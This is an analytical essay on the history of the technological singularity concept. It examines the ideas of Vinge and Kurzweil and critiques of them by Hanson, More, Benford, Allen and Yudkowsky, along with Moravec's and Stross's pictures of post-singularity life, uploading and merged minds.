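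In 1998 Vinge described the worst case of a race between two states to achieve superhuman intelligence. Each believes that the first to succeed will win permanently, and each spies on the other with ever better technology. The race comes down to its final hours, when both take very big risks. He thought this might lead to human extinction.

Vinge wrote that people could still influence the singularity by choosing its starting conditions, just as small things set off even the largest avalanche. But he added that it might not be clear which nudge was the right one.

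### Starting from people

Three of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence enhance humans. He called two of them, computer networks and human-computer interfaces, "intelligence amplification", or IA. He thought IA was probably a much easier route than building an artificial mind from nothing, because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans and engineers can build on the result without fully understanding it first. He also thought IA was well under way, mostly unnoticed, and that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

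Several of the projects he recommended were modest. He wanted chess tournaments to admit human-computer teams, engineers to develop portable devices that let people use the network away from a desk, and office software to let a group work as "a combination organism". He thought the internet was advancing faster than the other projects and that people vastly underestimated it.

Other proposals involved surgery. A direct link to the brain carrying only 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise communicate only by choosing from menus. Tapping the optic nerve might provide about a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place a vast web of electrodes very precisely. Adding a new channel while preserving sight would be far harder. Vinge proposed experiments on animal embryos because a brain might learn to use a connection that was present as it grew.

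Vinge had hoped to find that intelligence amplification (IA) was clearly the safer approach, but he admitted that he had not. He wrote that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and that millions of years of evolution have led humans to treat competition as deadly. A mind designed from scratch might be kinder than one with animal origins. He concluded only that people should consider IA and that it might give them more options.

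### Stent's golden age

Vinge compared his singularity with a future that has just as much technology but no superhuman minds. He took it from the molecular biologist Gunther Stent, whose 1969 book *The Coming of the Golden Age* is subtitled *A View of the End of Progress*. In Vinge's version, hardware improves until the early 2000s and then levels off, because people can neither manage the complexity of designing better hardware nor automate the design work. They have some very powerful machines, but the machines never "wake up". Progress would end, though people would probably think of the period as a golden age.

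The two futures, with and without superhuman intelligence, look the same for years, and the same chips and networks lead to both. They diverge when the problems become too hard for human designers. If something more intelligent than humans exists by then, it continues the work and progress speeds up. If not, people own more technology than they can use, which is the "glut of technical riches" that Vinge thought von Neumann's ordinary progress would lead to. Vinge called superhumanity the essence of the singularity because he thought fast progress could not last without it. He noted that Stent had made much the same point by saying that the development of transhuman intelligence would be enough to overturn Stent's own forecast.

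The contrast depends on human ability reaching a limit, which is open to doubt. Hanson pointed out in 1998 that groups already understand things that no single member does and manage systems too complex for any one person. He saw no reason to expect progress to halt without superhuman minds.

However, *The Singularity and Schools* (Socrates, 2012) reports an interview in which Vinge said he still defined the singularity as he had in 1993, as using technology to create superhuman intelligence or to become superhumanly intelligent.

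### The dispute over speed

The most careful early criticism of Vinge came from people who mostly liked his idea. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson explains that talk about the singularity tended to wander from topic to topic without examining any closely, so he invited 34 people to write comments. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to each. From 6 to 20 September 1998, anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians email list. The invitees included Good, Stent, Drexler, Minsky, Moravec and the physicists Freeman Dyson and Frank Tipler, all of whom Vinge had cited in 1993, but none of these seven sent a comment. Most of the thirteen who did were transhumanists or science fiction writers.

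Vinge was used to audiences who doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one. Most of these commenters accepted that this was possible, but many objected to his claim that superhumans would be unknowable. The other main dispute was over how fast change would happen.

Hanson thought many people imagined a single engineer repeatedly redesigning itself to be 1% smarter, with each round equally hard. If the first round takes a year and each later round goes 1% faster than the last, the engineer's intelligence reaches infinity after 101 years. But, as with Chalmers's self-designing computers, the runaway disappears if each round is also 1% harder. Hanson expected the task to get harder, because people make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and further years of schooling eventually add less. Factory workers improve quickly at a new job and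 then more slowly. Average IQ scores had risen a great deal over a century, but at a steady rate. Computers had made engineers much more capable for decades, but chips were not improving any faster than before.

Hanson also distinguished a one-time jump in output from a lasting change in its growth rate. If thinking becomes cheaper, the world produces more, but output doesn't necessarily keep growing faster afterwards. He accepted that growth might speed up as the world economy gets larger, but that would have been happening for millennia and gave no reason to expect anything beyond the existing trend.

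His examples are good evidence that improvement gets harder, but weaker evidence against the loop Vinge had in mind, because none involves a mind that can rebuild itself. People with higher IQ scores did not use them to redesign the human brain. The engineers come closest, since they used better computers to design better computers, but they still relied on human brains, which were not improving nearly as fast.

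Max More, a philosopher and one of the founders of the Extropian movement, doubted two assumptions. One was that superintelligence would follow quickly and almost automatically from human-level AI, which Vinge had called "only a small leap" in a 1995 interview with *Wired*. More replied that the world already had plenty of human intelligence, and cognitive scientists had not yet used it to make anybody much smarter. He saw no reason why machines of the same ability should do better. He also thought running them faster would help less than people imagined, and used Vinge's own example against him, arguing that a very fast dog still can't play chess. Humans already speed up research by dividing it among many people, he said, and a fast mind would still have to wait for its experiments.

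The other assumption was that everything would change within weeks once a superintelligence existed. According to More, this assumption came more easily to a computer scientist than to an economist. He argued that a superintelligence would need money, allies and factories, and would have to work mostly at the pace of the organisations it dealt with. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity improved much. He allowed that great gains in intelligence might come in years, decades or even centuries, which would be fast by historical standards, but he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity".

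A lone superintelligence surrounded by slow institutions would probably be as limited as More says. But if it is software, its owners can copy it, so it might not stay alone for long, and More accepted that millions of very fast minds working together would bring swift improvements. Yudkowsky, also among the thirteen, took the opposite extreme, writing that once a program could improve its own design, the last stage might take a fraction of a second.

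Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, objected that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term", and that such a term always exists. In physics, a resistive term is the part of an equation that represents friction or drag. The runaway in which speed equals 4/(4 − *t*) follows from the rule that speed *x* grows at a rate of *x*²/4. Multiplying that rate by (1 − *x*/100) adds a drag that hardly matters while *x* is small but stops growth at *x* = 100.

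| Years elapsed | Runaway | Runaway with drag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.97 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 6.9 |
| 4 | infinite | 28 |
| 4.3 | no value | 98 |

For most of the first three and a half years, an observer could hardly tell the two apart. Benford is right that even a little friction removes the infinity, but Vinge never claimed there would be one. That friction exists also doesn't show how high the curve goes before friction limits it, and a world that becomes a hundred times faster within about four years has still had an upheaval.

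Benford had in mind everyday problems such as breakdowns and power failures. He also thought that any minds that raced ahead would still depend on the rest of humanity for their physical needs and would have to defend themselves against its anger. Vinge disagreed with this second point and expected such minds to have their own infrastructure before long.

When discussing speed, Vinge mostly returned to his analogy with natural selection. He told Bostrom that extremely rapid progress was "just a plausible side effect" of superintelligence, and told More that he expected a very fast transition but hoped for a slow one, because it would be much safer. His reply to Hanson was mainly about whether humans could understand superhuman minds, and it left the economic argument largely unanswered. Vinge could make concessions about speed without giving up his claim, because speed was not part of his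 definition of the singularity, and he would have to count More's Surge as one if it included real superintelligences.

Vinge also argued against himself in his reply to More. He imagined that it is 2050, the singularity has not happened, and somebody has to explain why that was obvious all along. He proposed "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the maximum possible effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. If hardware a thousand times better gives 3 units of effectiveness, hardware a million times better gives 6, and hardware a trillion times better gives 12. Exponential growth in hardware would then produce only linear gains in software, a pattern that Thorstad later pointed to in chess. Vinge did not claim that the law was true, and he admitted that he had not defined "effectiveness" exactly.

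In that future, every attempt to build a very large and complex system fails, and progress stalls much as it does in Stent's golden age. Vinge suggested watching how people built their most powerful systems. If they kept using deterministic engineering methods, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to less predictable methods from biology, he thought a singularity was likely, and that within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be easiest to describe as animals.

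## How did Kurzweil change the idea?

Vinge based his argument for the singularity on what greater minds could do, and he left open whether hardware and software would advance enough to produce them. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who worked on text recognition, speech recognition and music synthesisers, started with the hardware. He took up forecasting for practical reasons. In a talk from about 2001, which Kurzweil (2020) reprinted in *celebrating*, an anniversary selection of his essays, he said that most inventors fail because the market isn't ready, even when their inventions work. He compared inventing to surfing, where one has to catch the wave at the right time, and he began to model how fast technologies improve.

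Kurzweil's first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, written in the 1980s, ended with machines matching human intelligence sometime between 2020 and 2050. He found it hard to see past that point, much as Vinge's novelists had. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he asked what life would be like afterwards. According to the profile *Kurzweil's law* (2001), he foresaw computers with sophisticated emotions demanding civil rights. Over the next six years he turned the forecast into a theory of history and used Vinge's word "singularity" for its climax, but with a different meaning.

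### Faster change or greater minds

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) defined the singularity as technological change so rapid and profound that it amounts to "a rupture in the fabric of human history". He also called it the nearly vertical phase of exponential growth. Vinge had considered a mind greater than any human one essential to the singularity. Kurzweil's definition doesn't mention such a mind, although he expected minds of this kind to drive the later acceleration.

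The difference affects the date of the singularity. In his published answers to questions about *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil predicts that machines will match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s and then far surpass it, but he calls this "just the precursor". He dates the singularity itself to 2045, when he expects progress to be too fast for unenhanced humans to follow. Vinge defines the singularity as the arrival of superhuman intelligence, which on Kurzweil's timetable should happen in the early 2030s, more than ten years earlier.

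Kurzweil defines the singularity relative to an observer who can't keep up, but he was inconsistent about what that observer would notice. Kurzweil (2005) writes in *The Singularity Is Near* that history will appear to rupture from the perspective of unenhanced humans. In the earlier talk he had said that people who stay biological "really won't notice it", except that machines will seem to be their "transcendent servants". Both could be true if the machines did most of their thinking out of sight, but it would be odd to call the change a rupture in history if the people living through it didn't notice.

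### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law has three parts, and the first is feedback. People use the best methods of one stage to create the next, so each stage takes less time. He sees the same process in biology, where DNA provided a record of evolution's experiments, which sped up later ones. His engineering example, in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), is that people designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, while later designers used computers to work out many of the details.

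The second part explains how growth can continue when every technology has limits. Any one method improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off, forming an S-curve on a graph. Engineers then switch to another method and start a new S-curve. Kurzweil counts five methods of computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes without losing the vacuum, they moved to transistors. Moore's law is the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over, so its end would not refute him.

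A series of S-curves adds up to an exponential only if each new method arrives on time; otherwise, growth plateaus. As evidence that new methods do arrive, Kurzweil cites the four such changes computing had already gone through. That is a short record, and it comes from a field where the changes went well. In aviation, nothing has replaced jet engines since they took over from propellers on long flights, and airliners cross the Atlantic no faster than they did in the 1960s. Kurzweil claims that the law applies to all technology, but the measurements he trusts most come from information technology, where the claim is much easier to defend.

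The third part is that the growth rate itself grows. Kurzweil plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, for 49 calculators and computers of the twentieth century. He used a logarithmic scale, on which steady exponential growth makes a straight line, but his line curved upwards. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

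Kurzweil offers a simple mathematical model of this. Computer power *V* is proportional to *W*, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and *W* grows at a rate proportional to *V*. Both therefore grow exponentially, like money at compound interest. He then adds that spending on computers, *N*, also grows exponentially. Knowledge now accumulates at a rate proportional to *N* × *V*, so its percentage growth rate also rises exponentially, which makes the growth double exponential. Kurzweil makes an algebra mistake here and writes a formula with *t*² in the exponent, which grows more slowly, but the correct solution to his equation is a double exponential.

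Kurzweil's argument is weak in assuming that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge. Hanson and Thorstad would reject this assumption because they argue that improvement gets harder. Growth in spending can't provide the extra acceleration forever either. Kurzweil notes that the computer industry grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to more than a trillion dollars a year, and at that size it has far less room to outgrow the rest of the economy.

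### How he arrived at 2045

The formula that Kurzweil fitted to his twentieth-century data gives the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys in any year *y*:

10^(6 × 3.4^((*y* − 1900)/100) − 11)

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 14 months |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
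| 2049 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 8 months |

To compare these speeds with a brain's, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. For all humankind, which he rounded to ten billion brains, the total is 2 × 10²⁶. In 2001 he concluded that $1,000 would buy the capacity of one brain in about 2023 and of all human brains in about 2049. The formula gives both dates to within a year.

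By 2005 he had halved his estimate for the brain to 10¹⁶ and expected $1,000 to buy that much by 2020. He chose 2045 because the machine intelligence created in that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he was writing. His figures fit together as follows:

1. One brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second, so ten billion brains perform 10²⁶.
2. A billion times that is 10³⁵.
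3. A trillion dollars a year, roughly what people already spent on computers, is a billion lots of $1,000.
4. Each $1,000 must therefore buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, as much as all human brains together.

Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy computing power equal to one human brain in 2020, a thousand brains by 2030 and ten billion by 2045. The full increase takes about 33 doublings in 25 years, or one every nine months. The first ten doublings take a year each, so the other 23 must happen in fifteen years, at less than eight months each. The 2045 date therefore depends on growth continuing to speed up.

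Errors in the estimate of the brain's computing capacity matter much less. If the brain does a thousand times more computing than Kurzweil thought, machines need ten more doublings to match it, which would take at most ten years at his pace. Kurzweil makes this point himself, and it is an advantage of reasoning from exponential growth. But he is comparing numbers of calculations. He accepts that raw capacity doesn't produce intelligence without the right software, and a billionfold increase in calculations may not increase insight by as much.

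Kurzweil chose the factor of a billion. If he had chosen a million times all human intelligence instead, his date would have been about seven years earlier. On his figures for 2030, a trillion dollars would already buy a hundred times the capacity of all human brains. Nothing special happens to the curve in 2045, because a double exponential, like a steady exponential, never becomes infinite. His formula gives about 10⁵⁸ for 2100. He accepts this, having written in 2001 and 2005 that there is mathematically "no discontinuity", and in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) he described "singularity" as a metaphor. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, says in its analysis *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* that it is unclear why the events he predicts for the early 2030s wouldn't already be a "profound and disruptive transformation", while those of the mid-2040s would.

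In 2024 Kurzweil wrote that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as when the 2005 book came out. Over roughly eighteen years, that is one doubling every sixteen months. The pace had not reached the yearly doubling he claimed in 2005, let alone exceeded it. At sixteen months each, the 33 doublings between one brain and all brains would take 44 years instead of 25. He nevertheless wrote that the world was on schedule and kept the date of 2045. He now said that people would gain "millions of times" the computing power that biology gave them. This is an easier target than the earlier billion, though the measures differ, and the change shows how loosely the date is tied to any particular threshold.

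### Merging with the machines

Vinge had also proposed amplifying human intelligence, but he was unsure that this would be safer and expected the human era to end in any case. Kurzweil made the merger of people and machines central to the singularity. In his 2005 account, robots the size of blood cells travel through the brain's capillaries and work with its neurons. The biological part of a person's intelligence keeps a fixed capacity, while the machine part at least doubles every year. By 2024 he was describing layers of virtual neurons on remote computers linked to the brain. Kurzweil therefore rejects the contrast between people and machines behind Vinge's fear that machines would replace us, writing that future machines "will be human, even if they are not biological".

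His own growth rate makes that claim harder to defend. If the machine part began at 1% of a person's biological capacity and doubled every year, it would match the biological part in about seven years and be a thousand times larger ten years after that. Someone who merged at thirty would be 99.9% machine at forty-seven, and would differ little in capacity from a machine that had never been human. The merger would still matter to the person, who might experience it as one continuous life but would not survive being replaced.

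Whether a post-singularity civilisation would still be human depends largely on what "human" means. Kurzweil describes humans as the species that seeks to go beyond its limits, and he expects the word to come to include nonbiological beings. Vinge could describe the same civilisation as one in which the human era had ended.

Kurzweil first argued that people can see beyond the singularity by comparing them with physicists, who can work out conditions behind an event horizon. This relied on people having "sufficient powers of abstraction", and in 2005 he admitted that he found looking beyond the singularity "difficult, although not impossible". The merger gives him a second argument, that people who merge with machines will understand more as the world becomes stranger. In 2024 he came closer to Vinge, writing that the singularity metaphor captures people's inability to comprehend such a radical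 shift with their present intelligence, but he still expected them to improve their minds quickly enough to adapt.

The first argument supports less than Kurzweil concludes from it, because his curve forecasts only how much computing a dollar will buy. A medieval scribe who knew exactly how many books would be printed in 1900 would still not have known what was in them. To describe life after the singularity, Kurzweil needs other premises that his curve doesn't support, such as that machines will care about their human origins. The second argument may reassure people who expect to live through the change, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know now what the world will be like.

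### How dependable is the curve?

Kurzweil grants that nobody can predict which company, product or technical standard will succeed. He compares technology to a gas, in which the path of any one molecule is unpredictable but the pressure and temperature follow reliable laws. He argues that the interaction of many chaotic projects likewise produces a smooth overall trend.

The comparison with a gas explains how a trend can be smoother than its parts, but a gas is predictable because its molecules, unlike engineers and investors, don't respond to forecasts. Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, thought that Moore's law was just "a set of industry expectations and goals". Kurzweil's answer is that computing was already improving exponentially in the days of mechanical calculators, long before a chip industry existed to set targets. That is a good answer to Isaac, but it doesn't show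 that the growth must continue.

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical chapter, describes Kurzweil as treating an exponential trend as proof that the singularity is inevitable, not just likely. He did write in 2001 that he could "confidently predict" that the growth of computing would continue. But his feedback mechanism gives only a reason to expect more growth, and his data show only that growth has lasted a long time. Von Foerster's population curve was also supported by a feedback mechanism and a long record of growth.

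Kurzweil acknowledges that rabbit populations grow exponentially only until the food runs out, but he argues that technology draws on "relatively unbounded" resources: its own growing store of methods and the variety of human ingenuity and market conditions. He expects the physical limits on computing to matter only after the end of this century. His argument is more convincing for ideas than for the factories, power stations and budgets that computing also depends on.

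### Who chooses the milestones?

Kurzweil's larger claim is that progress as a whole is accelerating, though this has no unit of measurement comparable to calculations per dollar. He says that the rate of "paradigm shifts", or basic changes of method, doubles every decade, and that the twenty-first century will therefore see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. If progress in each decade is twice as fast as in the last, the first decade supplies 20 years' worth, the second 40 and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly instead of in steps, the total is nearer 15,000.

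His evidence for this acceleration is a chart of milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. He plots how long ago each one happened against the time until the next, using logarithmic scales, and the points lie close to a straight line. The gap between successive milestones shrinks from two billion years, between the origin of life and complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the Web.

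The obvious objection is that the choice of milestones determines the result. People know the recent past in detail, so they list the telephone and the computer separately but cover a hundred million years in one entry. Anyone who picked one event from a billion years ago, one from a hundred million years ago, one from ten million and so on would get a straight line, whatever had happened in between.

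Kurzweil replies that the trend doesn't depend on his selection of events. He combined fifteen lists, from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same acceleration. The physicist Theodore Modis had grouped the events from such lists into 28 clusters, which he called canonical milestones, and those showed it too. This clears Kurzweil of having picked events to suit himself, but averaging the lists can't remove a shared bias towards recent events, because their compilers all looked back from roughly the same date. Modis, whose analysis Kurzweil uses in his defence, doesn't believe in the singularity. He expects the growth of complexity to level off in an S-curve.

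The chart also doesn't show exponential growth. Life began roughly four billion years ago, and the wait for the next milestone took up about half of the time between then and now. The personal computer appeared about thirty years before Kurzweil's book, and the wait for the Web took up about half of that time. If each wait takes up half of the remaining time, the waits shrink to zero at a definite date, as they do for Chalmers's self-designing computers. On this chart, that date is the one from which Kurzweil counted "years ago". Taken literally, his "Countdown to Singularity" puts the singularity in about 2005. Change is faster now than in the Stone Age, but the chart can't be used to date a future event.

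### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves (2011) criticised the forecast, focusing on software. They accepted that a singularity might happen one day but expected it to be "a very long time coming". AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarises their argument that fast hardware isn't enough and that there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain scientifically, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. They argued that understanding the brain by 2045 would need a massive acceleration in science.

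They saw little prospect of one because of what they called the "complexity brake". The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as writing that the more closely researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find, so understanding it gets harder as they learn more. This is the reverse of Kurzweil's first principle, that each discovery makes the next one easier.

Kurzweil had already answered this in his talk of about 2001. The human genome contains about 800 million bytes of information, much of it repetitive, and he estimated that it would compress to 23 million bytes, a small fraction of the size of Microsoft Word. The genome specifies how the brain grows, so the brain's initial design can't be hopelessly complicated. The rest of its complexity comes from largely random wiring, which experience then prunes and strengthens. He also pointed out that the resolution of brain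 scans was improving exponentially, and that researchers had already modelled about two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions.

Allen and Greaves's objection holds up well as far as the brain itself is concerned. The genome argument limits the length of the instructions for building a brain, but not the work of understanding the result. The rules of chess fit on a page, yet people have studied their consequences for centuries. A genome also does nothing without a living cell, so the compressed genome leaves out some of the instructions. More detailed scans would help by supplying data, but Allen and Greaves's complaint was that the data are hard to understand.

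Understanding the brain then turned out to matter less than either side had assumed. By 2024 Kurzweil could point to AI systems that wrote essays and passed bar exams, and he credited new algorithms and very large amounts of data. Their developers had taken the third route and built systems from scratch without waiting for neuroscience. That weakens Allen and Greaves's case for a long delay. It also weakens Kurzweil's reasoning, since he had called copying the brain's design the "most compelling" way to get the software.

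### Yudkowsky's three schools

By 2007 people were using "singularity" to mean Vinge's idea, Kurzweil's or Good's, often in the same conversation. Yudkowsky (2007) complained that people were mixing the three into "Singularity paste" and separated them into schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Main advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past underestimates future change | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when key technologies will arrive | Kurzweil |
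| Event Horizon | Minds greater than human ones will make the future different in kind | Predicting such a mind takes one at least as intelligent, so the future is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
| Intelligence Explosion | More intelligent minds can improve intelligence further | The feedback runs away and quickly produces superintelligence | Good, Yudkowsky |

The Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI safe, still uses this division in its reference pages. The division fits Kurzweil better than Vinge, who told the Extropians only that progress would become "less understandable". Yudkowsky also mentions an older Extropian definition of the singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow. An S-curve has such a point, unlike an exponential. Yudkowsky objected that this definition only identifies a moment and doesn't explain why it would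 matter.

He thought the three core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. His example is someone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of AI more intelligent than humans to predict what 2099 will be like. If Vinge's strong claim is true, that person can't succeed, because they are trying to outguess a greater mind. If the strong claim about an intelligence explosion is true, the curve is also wrong, because human engineers set its pace and much faster minds would have taken over their work.

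Kurzweil doesn't accept the second conflict. He writes that machines redesigning themselves ever faster is "exactly what is predicted" by his formula, and that their arrival lets the trend continue once humans can no longer keep up. But he also imagines scientists a million times more intelligent than today's and a million times faster, who would make a century of progress in an hour. At that speed, eight months of design work takes 21 seconds. His formula requires computing to keep doubling every eight months or so in the late 2040s. For that to happen, each improvement would have to become harder, or wait longer on experiments and factories, by almost exactly enough to cancel the extra speed, and Kurzweil gives no reason why it would.

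## What is a post-singularity civilisation supposed to be like?

Vinge, Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec all tried to describe the civilisation they expected after the singularity. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec argued that technology and economic competition would lead within decades to a world where machines far exceed human intelligence, and he returned to that world in *Robot* (1999). The British novelist Charles Stross used the same ideas in *Accelerando* (2005), which follows one family through the twenty-first century and beyond. The book isn't a forecast, but Stross pays more attention than the other three to how particular people would fare.

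All four pictures assume that a mind is a pattern of information processing that could run on something other than a brain. If that is wrong, very capable machines might still exist, but nobody could transfer their mind to one, and many of the inhabitants in these pictures would be impossible.

### Who lives there?

Kurzweil divides the history of information into six epochs and places the inhabitants of a post-singularity civilisation at the end. Whatever stores and processes information in one epoch helps create its successor in the next.

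1. Physics and chemistry: atoms and molecules hold information in their structure.
2. Biology: DNA holds the instructions for a whole organism.
3. Brains: animals detect patterns and remember them.
4. Technology: humans store and process information outside their bodies.
5. Merger: human intelligence combines with the technology it created.
6. "The Universe Wakes Up": intelligence spreads out from Earth and reorganises the matter it reaches.

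In 2024 Kurzweil wrote that humanity was still in the fourth epoch. He expects the fifth to begin in 2029, when a machine passes the Turing test by conversing in writing so well that people can't tell it from a human. Evolution added about a cubic inch of brain every 100,000 years, far too slowly to keep up with computers, so he expects further growth to happen outside the skull. He thinks artificial layers added to the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, would let people form ideas more abstract than any they can now imagine.

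The first four epochs are a fair summary of the past, though they follow only the branch that led to people. The last two are a projection, and someone who knew only the first three could hardly have predicted the fourth. Each epoch continues after the next one begins. Most living things still have no brain, and bacteria are thriving billions of years after the second epoch began. The pattern therefore doesn't imply that merged minds would replace everyone else.

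In Moravec's account, the inhabitants of a post-singularity civilisation start out as machines. *The Age of Robots* describes robotics as imitating the evolution of animal minds, adding a few abilities at a time to machines that begin with about as much computing power as an insect's nervous system. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, he imagines four generations of general-purpose robots, each lasting about a decade, and expects robots to surpass humanity in mind and body in about fifty years. He regards them as humanity's children because they would grow out of human culture and learn human skills.

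People could join them by uploading, which means copying the workings of a brain into a computer so that the mind runs there. Moravec's best-known scenario is an operation on a conscious patient. A robot surgeon measures a thin slice of brain, simulates every neuron in it, and removes the slice once the simulation can replace it. The surgeon repeats this until the skull is empty. Because the patient has been awake throughout, Moravec concludes that the mind has moved to the machine.

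Suppose, though, that a better scanner could build the same simulation without cutting anything. The program would be identical, but the patient would still be alive, and probably wouldn't accept the program's existence as a reason to be killed. Operating slice by slice makes the procedure less alarming, but doesn't settle whether the program is the patient.

Moravec calls people who have left biology behind "Exes". In Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he pictures them living in space in strange bodies such as giant robotic bushes, whose branches divide into ever finer ones. Such a body could handle very small and very large objects at once. *Accelerando* similarly has uploaded people, their copies, and descendants so altered that the remaining humans call them the Vile Offspring.

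### What counts as one person?

Vinge thought the boundaries between minds would change the most. People can exchange thoughts only through speech, writing and gesture, which carry very little information compared with the connections inside a brain. He expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate at many different rates, some far higher than speech. If the link between two minds carried as much information as the links within each, it would be hard to say where one ended and the other began. Such minds could copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit the size of a problem.

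There is some evidence that the boundaries of a mind depend on its connections. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons have cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. In laboratory tests, each half can then respond to things the other half has not seen. Researchers still dispute whether such a patient has two minds or one, a question that hardly arises when the fibres are intact.

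Kurzweil also expects machines to pool their memories and intelligence, so that a million of them could become one and then separate again. He says humans call this falling in love but can do it only briefly and unreliably.

Distance would limit such mergers even if bandwidth did not. A signal travelling at the speed of light takes about 0.07 seconds to go halfway round the Earth. To a mind thinking a million times faster than a human, that would feel like more than eighteen hours. If a mind that fast were spread across a planet, the delays between its distant parts would make it behave more like a society than a single mind.

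Vinge also doubted that anyone could live forever without becoming somebody else. He thought a mind of fixed capacity would resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years. To avoid this, the mind would have to grow, and once it had grown enough, it might feel little kinship with the person it used to be.

The loop is a guess about habit and memory, and doesn't follow from the mind being finite. A memory of only a thousand bits has more possible states than the visible universe has atoms, so a human-sized mind would not run out of new thoughts in a few thousand years. The second half of the argument is more troubling, but it also applies to ordinary lives. Adults remember almost nothing of being three and share few of their former interests, yet hardly anyone thinks of growing up as a kind of death. Vinge would presumably answer that a vastly greater change might break a connection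 that growing up leaves intact.

In the 1998 discussion of Vinge's ideas, Alexander Chislenko called improvement beyond recognition "death forward". He proposed giving up the idea of a fixed identity and thinking of oneself as a process. This may relieve the fear of such change, but someone who wants to go on being a particular person will feel that it doesn't address their concern.

Vinge therefore thought that the new era would not fit ordinary ideas of good and evil, which he said were made for isolated, unchanging minds with weak links between them. For example, if someone commits a crime and then merges with ten innocent people, no one can punish the criminal alone. Consent and property raise similar problems. But pain would still be bad for whatever mind felt it, however that mind was divided up. Vinge's argument is therefore a bigger problem for the parts of ethics that depend on separate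 persons than for the parts concerned with suffering, and he still judged possible futures by how kind or cruel they would be.

Vinge expected some ethics to survive. One candidate was the Meta-Golden Rule, which says that people should treat their inferiors as they would like their superiors to treat them. He credited it to I. J. Good and recalled hearing about it in the 1960s. Vinge liked the rule but admitted that its benefit was hard to explain. Inferiors usually can't return the kindness, and a superior who might reward it may never turn up, or may not care how anyone behaved before.

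### How would they compete?

In 1996 Vinge wrote an essay, "Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?", for the British national science fiction convention. Many people fear a posthuman world because they think of evolution as a struggle in which one creature succeeds by destroying another. Vinge suggested two gentler models, bacteria and business corporations.

Bacteria can pass genes directly to one another, even between very different kinds. A strain that loses out in one place may still contribute genes that are useful elsewhere. Vinge compared the bacterial kingdom to a library containing four billion years of solutions, and doctors encounter some of those solutions whenever germs become resistant to an antibiotic. Corporations also compete, but few people die when one fails, and other firms can use its knowledge. Unlike bacteria, corporations vary hugely in size and can grow or shrink quickly.

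Vinge combined the two in a picture of a worldwide network with billions of nodes, many of them superhuman. Nodes with slow connections to the rest would have identities that a human might recognise, but those connections would keep changing. A very large being might form to work on an extremely complex problem, then break up into smaller beings, some only human-sized, for tasks that require moving around. Losers would share in the results. Vinge conceded that this world would still be frightening, because it undermines the idea of a lasting self, but he thought it need not be cruel.

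The models are less comforting than they look. Antibiotic resistance spreads because the drug kills bacteria that lack the resistance genes, so those genes survive while enormous numbers of cells die. When a company fails, its employees can walk away because they are separate from it, but a mind that a rival takes apart for its useful pieces has no separate members who could survive it. Vinge's society would preserve knowledge, which he valued highly, but it would offer less to anyone who cares who has that knowledge.

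In his essay *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec expected organisations of increasingly intelligent robots to spread through space and compete by making better use of the matter they already hold. He thought uploaded humans would do badly in this competition. A human mind expects a body and a world of solid objects, and simulating these would take computing power that competitors could use for thinking. An upload could reduce the computing power it needs by replacing parts of its mind with more efficient ones, but after enough replacements nothing human would be left.

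That is a serious objection to Kurzweil's merger. The human part of a merged person would already be a tiny share of the whole, and under competition, maintaining it would be a disadvantage. Kurzweil largely avoids the problem by writing as though there will be only one civilisation, with common purposes. He gives a reason to expect people and machines to become closely connected, but connection doesn't prevent rivalry, just as sharing the internet doesn't stop today's firms from competing fiercely on it.

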